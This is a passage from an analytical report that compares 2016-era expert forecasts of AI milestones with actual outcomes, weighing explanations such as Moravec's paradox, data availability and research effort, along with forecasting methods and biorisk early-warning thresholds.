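*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes some respondents' reasons for the order they expected. One thought that the third-grade milestone might come first, because better language processing could get a machine through the exam without giving it a child's intelligence. Two others expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than the Turing test. One of them thought that the test required the same abilities as the science, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. The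 other thought that a machine taking the test would have to hide its superiority.

Events so far favour the respondent who put third grade first. ChatGPT could do most third-grade schoolwork by 2022, though it still made mistakes that suggested it did not think like a child. The Turing test came later. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute conversations judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it had been told to act like a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. The difference supports the point about having to fake human traits.

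It is less clear whether the Turing test was passed before AI produced Nobel-quality science. There is no Nobel prize in mathematics, but some of the proofs OpenAI published in 2026 would be of similar importance if correct. If those proofs count, the Turing test came a year earlier. But AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that the survey team encouraged people who asked about the test to think of a one-hour version, because chatbots might pass a five-minute one through trickery. If the longer test is the right one, the two respondents who expected the science first could still be correct.

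AI Impacts also warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about human-level AI. That could make all their dates too early without changing the order. The sample of 21 people is a bigger limitation, because one or two more could easily have changed the balance of opinion.

Each person in the 2009 survey dated all four milestones, so their answers showed that they expected different orders. In the 2016 survey, mostly different people dated each milestone, so the combined order could be one that few of them would have given themselves.

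## Why were some tasks expected too early and others too late?

In 2023 Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than predicted in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The grades for late 2026 mostly support this. The table groups the 32 milestones by area, using the lenient grades and the combined estimates.

| Area | Milestones | Reached | Median years early, if reached | Open and at least two years overdue |
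|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, mathematics and physical laws | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Images and video | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Songs and novels | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Language and speech | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Games | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical tasks | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Games fit his pattern least well. Angry Birds and StarCraft are overdue, but AI reached five of the eight game milestones earlier than experts predicted, including the one for all Atari games, which came five years early.

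There are at least six possible explanations for the errors, and each implies something different about which tasks respondents should have misjudged.

### How much of the error is noise?

Each estimate comes from a few dozen answers, many of them round numbers. If this imprecision were the only problem, respondents would do no better than chance at ordering tasks with similar predicted dates, and their other mistakes would be spread across all kinds of task.

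Respondents did little better than chance at ordering tasks they placed less than two years apart. By this report's count, the actual order is known for 425 pairs of milestones under the lenient grades. Respondents ordered 61 of the close pairs correctly and 57 incorrectly, with two ties. When they placed tasks further apart, they ordered 206 pairs correctly and 99 incorrectly. Noise alone is therefore enough to explain 57 of the 156 pairs in the wrong order, more than a third.

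Of the other 99, 83 involve at least one of seven tasks. Respondents expected five of these too early (Angry Birds, laundry, StarCraft, telephone banking and LEGO) and two too late (the Putnam and publishable theorems). The 2023 survey had a larger sample, but its respondents still expected laundry and LEGO long before theorems.

The timing of the errors also suggests that they weren't random. Random errors should have made some tasks arrive one to three years late. Under lenient grading, every milestone that AI has reached came by its predicted year, and the five overdue ones are still unmet. Lenient grading assigns earlier dates, which may hide a few late arrivals, but it can't explain why those five remain unmet.

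### Did experts go by what is hard for people?

The best-known explanation is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but hard or even impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* that programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both very well without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seems difficult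 only because people are bad at it.

The paradox can explain forecasting errors if experts ignore it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" as one of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. One of her examples is from 2016, the year of the first survey, when the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person "less than one second of thought".

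If respondents judged tasks by how hard they are for people, they should have expected everyday tasks too early and feats of rare talent too late. The forecasts for laundry, LEGO, banking, the Putnam and theorems fit this pattern, but those for games don't. Respondents expected machines to beat the best people at Angry Birds, poker and StarCraft before they could recognise a platypus from one picture as well as a typical person. They also expected machines to match novices at an unfamiliar game six years after beating the best StarCraft players. Respondents clearly knew that games that are hard for people can be easy for machines, but they don't seem to have applied this to mathematics.

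#### Is the paradox true?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he points out that a proper test would need a sample of all tasks, rated for how hard they are for people and for machines. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers don't discuss these tasks because they find them dull or hopeless. The tasks they do discuss are hard for only people or only machines, so the paradox would look true even if it weren't.

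His complaint about the evidence seems right, since Moravec and Mitchell both argue from examples they chose. The survey's list allows a rough test, but it is somewhat biased in the same way because the survey team developed its questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers.

Nine of the 32 milestones are mainly about seeing, hearing, speaking or moving: the three image and video tasks, the three physical tasks, transcription, reading aloud and learning from subtitled films. On the lenient grades, AI has reached six of these nine and 17 of the other 23. A rule that ranks the other 23 first separates reached milestones from unreached ones only slightly better than chance, with a concordance of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Counting the five games that a machine plays from the screen as seeing tasks raises the concordance only to 0.58.

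Moravec's paradox fits the actual order poorly, because machines learned to see and hear before they could do advanced mathematics. They grouped unfamiliar objects by 2020 and transcribed noisy speech by 2022, but didn't reach the Putnam milestone until 2025. Some of Mitchell's own examples have also held up better than others. In mid-2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Among the survey's tasks, the paradox works well only for the two that involve handling objects.

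A defender of the paradox could reply that grouping photographs is only a small part of what a one-year-old can do with vision, and that Moravec had easier theorems in mind. Both points are fair, but they make the paradox less useful for predicting which specific tasks AI will master first.

Respondents in 2016 also had a good reason to doubt that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines. Narayanan notes that computer vision was a standard example of such a task until deep learning transformed it around 2012. After that progress, respondents might reasonably have expected machines to learn manual tasks next.

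### Were they extrapolating from the methods of 2016?

The survey opened on 3 May 2016, seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. The milestone descriptions in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* mention methods that were current at the time: AlphaGo, the deep Q-networks that had learned Atari games, and Neural GPUs, which had learned to add long numbers. The paper suggests that experts could use the steady trends in games and computer vision in their predictions.

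People who extrapolate from current methods should make accurate predictions for tasks those methods are close to achieving, and predict dates that are too late for tasks that need a new method. On the lenient grades, respondents' predictions were within two years of the actual dates for poker, factoid questions, transcription and translation, all of which had active research programmes in 2016.

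The late errors fit this explanation even better. Nine milestones came at least four years earlier than predicted. Language models, or systems built around them, achieved seven of these: the essay, open-ended questions, questions with no definite answer, explaining game moves, the laws of a virtual world, the Putnam and theorems. Almost all such models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The eighth, re-creating a filmed scene, was achieved with neural radiance fields, which date from 2020. Only the ninth, the Atari milestone, was achieved with a method that respondents already knew.

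The 2022 survey helps separate this explanation from human difficulty. The Putnam was no easier for people in 2022 than in 2016, so respondents who judged by human difficulty should still have predicted a distant date for it. Instead, the median dates for the Putnam and theorems moved more than 20 years earlier, while the dates for most other tasks moved later. By then, OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 had been public for two years. Theorems still had the latest predicted date in 2022, though, so human difficulty may have kept some influence.

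Methods that were new at the time may also explain why respondents expected robots to fold laundry at human speed by 2022. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley folded towels reliably but took more than 20 minutes over each one, which gave little reason to expect such speed. But in March 2016 Google described up to 14 robot arms that had improved with practice over 800,000 attempts to grasp objects. Deep learning had just started to work on robots, and respondents may have expected it to advance as quickly there as it had in vision. Progress was slower, and according to Popular Science, robots couldn't peel a banana until 2022.

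Games fit less well. Respondents put four of the eight games among their first six tasks, as one might expect so soon after AlphaGo, but they expected only two of those four too early.

Another weakness of this explanation is that it can account for almost any task that came sooner than expected, because there is nearly always some new method to credit. It would have been of little use in 2016 for predicting which tasks the next method would make possible.

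### Data, checking and reliability

A machine can learn from vast amounts of text, code and recorded sound, and it can practise a video game millions of times in simulation. Nobody had a comparable record of people folding clothes. If data determines the order, AI should master the tasks with the most data first.

For 22 of the milestones, a machine can learn from large collections of text, sound or images, or from simulated practice. It can't for the other ten, because laundry and LEGO need physical practice, telephone banking depends on recorded calls that banks mostly keep private, and the wording of the remaining seven restricts what the machine may learn from. Those seven are sorting, the 20-minute Atari task, the unfamiliar game, recognising an object from one picture, Go, the newly discovered language and subtitled films.

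| Learning material | Milestones | Reached (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 22 | 19 |
| Scarce or restricted | 10 | 4 |

This division separates reached from unreached milestones with a concordance of 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the respondents' own order. The 0.75 overstates how well the division works, because the milestones were sorted after the results were known. Moving banking to the plentiful group, for instance, lowers the figure to 0.69. The contrast is still large, and it is especially clear in Go. A machine with unlimited practice beat one of the world's best players before the survey began, but ten years later no machine has done so with only as many games as a person plays.

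#### When failure is cheap

Many examples help a machine imitate people, but to match the best people it usually also needs a way to tell which of its attempts are good. Narayanan suggests that reasoning has advanced faster in chess than in law because a program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, whereas nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

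Mathematics turned out to be closer to chess, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean. A system can therefore make thousands of bad attempts and keep the good one. OpenAI's unreleased model seems to have solved only about one problem in eleven. That success rate would make a shirt-folding robot useless, but it was enough to astonish mathematicians.

Robots therefore need to be far more reliable to count as successful. The American start-up Sunday Robotics said in July 2026 that its wheeled robot Memo folded clothes in unfamiliar homes with a 99.1% success rate (News Anyway, *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success*, 2026). If that is the rate per garment, Memo still fails on about one garment in 110, and a person has to fix each failure.

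Robot data is also slow to collect. Sunday pays people to do chores in sensor-fitted gloves, which cost about $200 a pair to make and match the shape of Memo's hands. BGR's *China's Robot Schools Are Training Humanoids To Fold Clothes And Wipe Tables* describes a centre in Hubei province where as many as 100 robots at a time repeat such tasks. The data may not suit another company's robot. As Fung explains, robots differ in their hands, joints, cameras and balance, so the same movement can give a different result. By contrast, any language model can train on the same text.

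The contrast between folding clothes and running supports this explanation over Moravec's. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills and locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the highest peaks. But robots beat the human running record in 2026 and still can't fold clothes like a shop employee. Engineers can train a running robot in simulation, where thousands of copies can fall over without damaging a real robot. Cloth is much harder to simulate. Fung adds that a running robot has a clear task and a predictable track.

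#### Combining evolution and data

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) tries to improve the paradox's account of which tasks are hard for machines by also considering how much data is available for each task. He argues that the human genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's connections, so evolution can only have improved how the brain learns. This improvement should be greatest for skills that are both ancient and valuable for survival. Machines can make up for worse learning methods with more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Erdil therefore expects machines to master first the tasks that have plenty of data and for which evolution has done little to improve human learning.

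He also offers a rough way to judge how much evolution has shaped people for a task. Everyone is good at the tasks it has shaped people for most, so the best people should be only slightly better than average. The Putnam math competition is an extreme case of the opposite, because the best students score far higher than the median student.

Erdil made his forecast in December 2024, before the Putnam and theorem results. He expected abstract mathematics, software, novels and music to come before dexterous work such as plumbing and surgery. The mathematics came within two years, while the forecast for novels is still unresolved. Running counts against his theory, because it is an ancient and valuable skill that machines have mastered. Erdil called the theory speculative, but its record is respectable and better than the survey's.

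### Did the effort go elsewhere?

Researchers don't spread their work evenly over all tasks. In his 1998 paper, Moravec estimated that the computing power available to most AI programs hardly changed between 1960 and 1990. Chess was the main visible exception, because its prestige led IBM, AT&T, Cray and others to lend their best machines. Checkers was less glamorous, and a program that had been beating the human champion since 1994 received little notice.

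If effort explains the errors, the overdue tasks should be the ones researchers neglected. That is plausible for Angry Birds, LEGO and StarCraft, three of the five overdue tasks. Mostly small university teams have worked on Angry Birds, and LEGO has attracted few large projects. DeepMind put a lot of effort into StarCraft but moved on to other work after 2019 without beating the top professionals.

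Banks and their suppliers, by contrast, have strong reasons to automate phone calls, and laundry is now one of the most popular goals in robotics. One company alone, Sunday, raised $165 million in 2026. 中村 (2026) explains in *家庭用ロボットは、なぜ洗濯物たたみから始まるのか* that several companies have started with folding laundry because almost every household has laundry and a dropped towel doesn't break or hurt anyone. A Japanese company had already shown a folding machine called Laundroid in 2015, the year before the survey, but never managed to sell it because it was expensive and unreliable.

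The forecasts were about feasibility, so a lack of effort on a task doesn't necessarily make them wrong. If a leading lab could have beaten people at Angry Birds within a year, the forecast was right and only looks wrong in the public record. But neglect can also make a task infeasible. A lab with one year relies on methods and data that others have spent many years developing, and these may not exist for a neglected task.

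It is also hard to tell whether AI mastered a task early because the task was easy or because researchers put more effort into it. AI companies worked intensively on mathematics in 2025 and 2026, partly because the answers are easy to check and progress was quick. Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox describes which problems researchers find worthwhile. That doesn't explain laundry, which researchers have found worthwhile for years without mastering it.

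### Were the standards too different?

The milestones set very different standards. A machine must beat the best human players at Angry Birds but only match the median employee at folding laundry. If the standard determined the order, tasks with low standards should have been achieved first, and respondents who paid too little attention to the standards would have expected tasks with high standards too early.

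| Standard in the wording | Milestones | Reached (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| Best people, or top of a chart, list or field | 9 | 5 |
| Experts or professionals | 6 | 5 |
| Ordinary workers, pupils or speakers | 6 | 4 |
| Novices | 2 | 2 |
| No human standard | 9 | 7 |

AI has reached a slightly smaller share of the tasks with the highest standard than of the others, but with nine tasks this difference could easily be chance. The highest-standard group also includes theorems and the Putnam, the two tasks that AI reached earliest relative to their predicted dates.

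The high standard of play required explains one of the seven large errors, the one for StarCraft. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, so if the milestone had required only the level of a strong amateur, it would have come three years early, at least under the lenient rule.

The two Atari milestones show that other parts of the wording can matter more. Respondents expected machines with 20 minutes of practice to beat novices two years before machines with unlimited practice beat professional testers, presumably because the novice task sounds easier. On the lenient grades, the professional milestone was met first, in 2020, because the limit on practice made more difference than the quality of the opposition.

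Matching the median person can also sound like a modest standard, but its difficulty depends on the task. Most shop employees fold clothes quickly and well, so matching the median employee is nearly as hard as matching the best. In the Putnam math competition, by contrast, a machine could have outscored the median entrant by solving part of one problem.

### Laundry against the Putnam

Respondents expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before matching the best Putnam entrants, but machines matched the best entrants first, in 2025. Some explanations account for this reversal much better than others.

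Noise can't explain it, because laundry is far ahead of the Putnam in both framings. No reasonable reading of the answers changes the order.

The result is more surprising because the laundry task requires AI to match only a median worker, while the Putnam requires it to match the best young mathematicians. Anyone judging by these standards would also have expected laundry to come first.

Differences in effort explain only a little of the forecasting error. Since about 2024, the largest AI companies have probably spent far more on mathematics than on laundry, which may have made the Putnam milestone arrive sooner. But companies were trying to automate laundry before the survey, years before they took any serious interest in competition mathematics.

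Respondents may have ordered the tasks by how hard they are for humans. Almost anyone can fold a shirt, but most students who enter the Putnam score close to zero. Respondents may also have judged by the AI methods of 2016, when robot arms had just begun to learn by practice and no general method existed for solving competition problems written in ordinary language. These two explanations are hard to tell apart here, and both could be true of the same respondent.

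The Putnam milestone came before laundry folding because language models could learn from a huge amount of written mathematics, try each problem many times and discard proofs that failed. Robots had to collect their data one garment at a time, and their failed attempts counted against them.

The lack of data may be easing. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Sunday's robot Memo spent several weeks of autumn 2026 in 20 homes that were new to it. It folded 1,860 items in 121 jobs and ran without remote control for 99.8% of the working time. These are Sunday's own figures, and they don't compare Memo's speed or neatness with a shop employee's, so the milestone remains open. But they are the strongest public evidence so far that a robot can handle real clothes in real homes, and they came four years after the predicted date.

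### What could anyone have known in 2016?

Respondents could have considered some of these explanations when they made their predictions, while others are mostly hindsight. The explanations also imply different answers about which of the nine remaining tasks should come next, so later events can test them.

| Explanation | Usable in 2016? | Should come sooner | Should come later |
|---|---|---|---|
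| Noise | Yes | No order implied | No order implied |
| Human difficulty (Moravec's paradox) | Yes | StarCraft, Go, best-seller | Laundry, LEGO |
| Methods of the day | Only as a warning | Depends on the next method | Depends on the next method |
| Data and checking | Partly | Angry Birds, StarCraft | LEGO, Go, newly discovered language |
| Effort | Partly | Laundry, telephone banking | Angry Birds, StarCraft, Go |
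| Different standards | Yes | Laundry, telephone banking | Angry Birds, StarCraft, Go, best-seller |

Applying Moravec's paradox consistently in 2016 would have improved some forecasts and worsened others. Forecasters would have moved laundry later and the Putnam competition earlier, which would have corrected the two worst forecasts. But they would also have moved transcription and object recognition later, although those forecasts were already slightly too late.

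The sample sizes and the wording were also public, so a careful reader could have known at the time that gaps of a year or two meant nothing. They could also have noticed that Angry Birds had no large sponsor, but they couldn't have known how many companies would later work on laundry.

The explanation based on data and checking fits the actual order best, but it is harder to classify because only part of it was available in 2016. People already knew that text was plentiful, that robot data was scarce and that computers could check proofs. Hardly anyone knew that a program trained to predict text would become good at mathematics. Without that knowledge, plentiful text would have suggested better translation and search, which respondents did expect.

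The clearest upcoming test is whether AI masters laundry or Angry Birds first. If data and checking were all that mattered, Angry Birds should come first, because simulated practice is easy to get and the game is scored automatically. Laundry should come first if effort matters more, and that now looks more likely, given Memo's results and the money invested in it. That outcome would also support Narayanan's warning that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Vision also seemed permanently hard until a breakthrough made it ordinary within a few years.

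Erdil expected writing a best-selling novel to be among the earlier tasks, because there is plenty of text to learn from and humans began writing recently in evolutionary terms. But no test can show within seconds whether a novel will hold readers' interest for 300 pages. If robots are folding clothes in shops before a machine-written novel becomes a best-seller on its merits, quick feedback will have mattered more than he allowed.

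## Are there better ways to tell which AI capabilities will come first?

Some methods beat AI researchers' judgement on particular kinds of task, but nobody has shown that any of them can put very different tasks in the right order. Trained forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics at least as badly as the researchers did. How long a task takes people is a good guide to which software tasks AI will manage first, but it would have put folding laundry among the earliest milestones in the survey. Extending the trend in test scores works only for tasks that already have scores.

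The order also matters for safety, because AI developers treat success at easier tasks as a sign that dangerous ones are close.

### Trained forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to predict events, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and the others were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

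Four of these concerned AI's results on particular tests. MATH contains problems from maths competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

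| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad surprised both groups most. AI researchers seem to have done better on a similar question. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2022 survey expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants by 2027, which is much more optimistic than a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold, though the two competitions differ.

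These errors are mostly about pace. All four tests involve language or mathematics, so we can't tell from them whether the participants would have avoided the researchers' mistake about laundry. The tournament also asked when AI would write a *New York Times* best-seller, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, but that question hasn't been resolved.

Participants were too optimistic about some physical technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Underestimating software and overestimating machinery looks like the mistake about theorems and laundry, although carbon capture also depends on prices and government policy.

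#### Metaculus and a later panel

Metaculus, a website where people earn points for accurate forecasts, has a longer record. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's tally of 1,373 yes-or-no questions from the site. Its forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often an event has happened before, by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. Alexander calls the improvement on AI questions about half as big, though 0.88 is 70% of 1.25. A good score on separate yes-or-no questions doesn't show that the site's forecasts would put AI tasks in the right order.

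Before July 2025, when AI systems that were not open-source reached gold standard, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026. In November 2025 DeepSeek released an open model that it said had reached the same standard, so the forecast was probably only a few months late. But Metaculus users can update their forecasts at any time, and they had probably seen more progress than the tournament's participants had in 2022.

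The Forecasting Research Institute has also regularly questioned a panel of more than 300 experts since June 2025. In the first rounds, 23% expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2030. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

The median expert on the panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, that happened in 2026 as well. On a physical task, the panel expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. It is too early to grade that forecast. If it proves too optimistic, the panel will have underestimated progress in mathematics relative to physical tasks, as the survey did.

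Asking a different profession would probably not help much. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy specialists. When the institute compared these groups in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce.

#### The AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest ran a survey for 2025 that is more useful for testing predictions of order, because the same people forecast several scores for the same date. Epoch AI analysed the results. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

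The table shows four of the five benchmarks. Cybench contains cybersecurity competition tasks, SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, and OSWorld contains simple tasks on a desktop computer. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised two of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
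| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents predicted the levels well. They were also nearly exact on the fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which compares AI systems with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. They forecast a score of 1.1, and the result was 1.13.

Respondents also ordered the four final scores correctly in five of the six possible pairs, reversing only Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. But someone who assumed that no score would change would have got the same result. Predicting which scores would rise most is a harder test. If the rises are measured from the scores after o3, respondents correctly picked OSWorld and Cybench as the two largest, and again ordered five of the six pairs correctly. If the rises are measured from the scores before o3, they ordered only three pairs correctly.

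Epoch found that some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity results, which could attract scrutiny. Anyone forecasting a public milestone has to predict both what models will be able to do and what companies will report.

The survey's other questions had larger errors:

- **Revenue:** respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.
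- **Public concern:** they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.
- **Biological and similar weapons:** they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for these from medium to high, which it did.

Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well on these questions as the rest.

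### How long the work takes people

Another approach is to time people doing various tasks and assume that AI will manage the shorter ones first. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR tested this on 170 tasks, most of them in software. The models almost always completed tasks that take a skilled person less than four minutes, and completed fewer than one in ten of those that take more than about four hours. The logarithm of the human time explained about 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded.

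METR uses this relationship to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. If $h$ is the horizon and $t$ is the time a person needs, the chance of success is roughly

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As $h$ grows, models pass the 50% mark on short tasks before long ones, so the formula implies an order. It needs no opinion from anyone about which tasks are hard.

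However, tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ in difficulty for AI, depending on the kind of work. In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across other benchmarks and found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. By that measure, a two-minute job of clicking through menus was about as hard for AI as one to three hours of programming. Tesla's driver-assistance system also improved much more slowly than the models did at software.

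Eight of the survey's milestones show how this affects the order. The times below are rough guesses, except those for the race and the Putnam, which are known.

| Milestone | Time for a person | Reached (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a garment | Under a minute | Open |
| Handle a telephone-banking call | A few minutes | Open |
| Run five kilometres | 13 minutes | 2026 |
| Write a simple Python program | About 15 minutes | 2021 |
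| Write a history essay | A few hours | 2022 |
| Sit the Putnam competition | 6 hours | 2025 |
| Prove a publishable theorem | Months or years | 2026 |
| Write a best-selling novel | Months or years | Open |

For the five tasks from Python downwards, all of which produce text, ordering by human time gets nine of the ten pairs right and ties the other (theorems and novels). Respondents in 2016 got eight right, because they expected the novel before the Putnam and theorems. The method fails badly when the other three tasks are added, because folding and banking should have come before everything else and AI has reached neither.

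Using human working time to predict the order would therefore have repeated the survey's most obvious mistake. Working time seems best suited to comparing tasks of the same kind, such as a one-hour and a ten-hour programming job. Even for such comparisons, METR has too few tasks long enough to test the newest models. In May 2026 it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

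### Extending each benchmark's own trend

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 tournament were less accurate than a formula that simply extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't clearly beat the formula. However, these results cover all 38 questions, including those on energy and weapons. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur, which suits a simple formula.

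A test score can't go above 100%, so extending it in a straight line soon gives impossible answers. A common solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of tasks solved after $t$ years, $a$ sets the starting score and $b$ sets the speed. On this curve the log odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by the same amount every year, so two scores are enough to project a date. For example, OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year, which takes the log odds from −1.13 to 0.97, a rise of 2.10. Reaching 90% requires a further rise of 1.22, which would take about seven months at the same speed.

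The next table applies this to the AI Digest scores, treating the survey period as one year. Each column uses a different starting score but the same score for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | 90% expected, starting before o3 | 90% expected, starting after o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| OSWorld | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2026 | June 2027 |
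| FrontierMath | September 2026 | April 2029 |

The projected date for FrontierMath moves by more than two and a half years depending on whether o3 is included in the trend, but the projected order hardly changes. This suggests that trends may be a steadier guide to order than to pace, though it doesn't prove that the order is right.

Projecting from the earlier starting score gave the more accurate date. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, although Epoch had by then corrected errors in many of the problems. A projection from two points almost certainly needed some luck to be that accurate.

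The method needs a test with a history of scores above zero. Forecasters couldn't tell from the near-zero scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in March 2026 how close success was. In 2016, they had no useful scores for the Putnam or research mathematics either. Robots have been folding laundry for years, but each company reports success on its own garments under its own conditions. A forecaster can't easily draw one trend through those figures, let alone compare it with a trend in mathematics.

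Even a well-measured trend can change speed. Many AI Digest respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but Epoch estimates that it grew 4.8-fold.

### Easier tasks as early warnings

A developer can't safely wait to see whether its model helps someone make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes therefore test models on safer or easier tasks, and treat success as a reason to add protections. For instance, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses human experts' scores on biology tests as thresholds for concern. On a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, experts scored 38.4% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1%.

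AI companies' risk levels also imply an order. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, OpenAI and Anthropic both have a lower level for models that substantially help novices make weapons and a higher one for models that help experts develop new threats. This order is plausible but not guaranteed. Experts already have the laboratory skills that novices lack, so a model with good ideas but poor practical advice might help experts first.

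A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act before the danger arrives. If AI masters every task five years earlier than predicted but the gaps between tasks stay the same, the warning still works. If the dangerous capability comes before the one meant to warn of it, there is no warning, and people may take its absence as evidence that they are safe.

The survey's two Atari milestones are a harmless example, since AI reached them in the reverse of the predicted order. On the lenient grades, AI reached the novice milestone in 2021, a year after the professional one, so it came too late to serve as a warning.

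A warning can also come before the more serious capability, as expected, but leave little time to prepare. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026 and first classified one as "Critical" seven months later.

#### A virology result years ahead of the forecast

The best-known case of a warning sign appearing earlier than expected is from biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

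Most respondents expected AI to reach that standard after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median forecast was more than five years too late. AI had probably also reached another of the study's 13 capabilities, good performance on long questions about biological threats.

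According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to overtake human virologists dates from February 2024. That was before the forecasters answered, although beating the average virologist is easier than matching the top team.

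So some of the forecasters' error was about what models could already do. Respondents in 2022 made the same kind of error when they predicted that poker was five years away. The forecasters' error was more understandable, because SecureBio and its partners did not publish the test until 2025.

#### Did the warning come before the danger?

AI models may do well on a written test of a dangerous ability before they have the ability itself. In a trial by the non-profit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is harmless to people.

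Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results.

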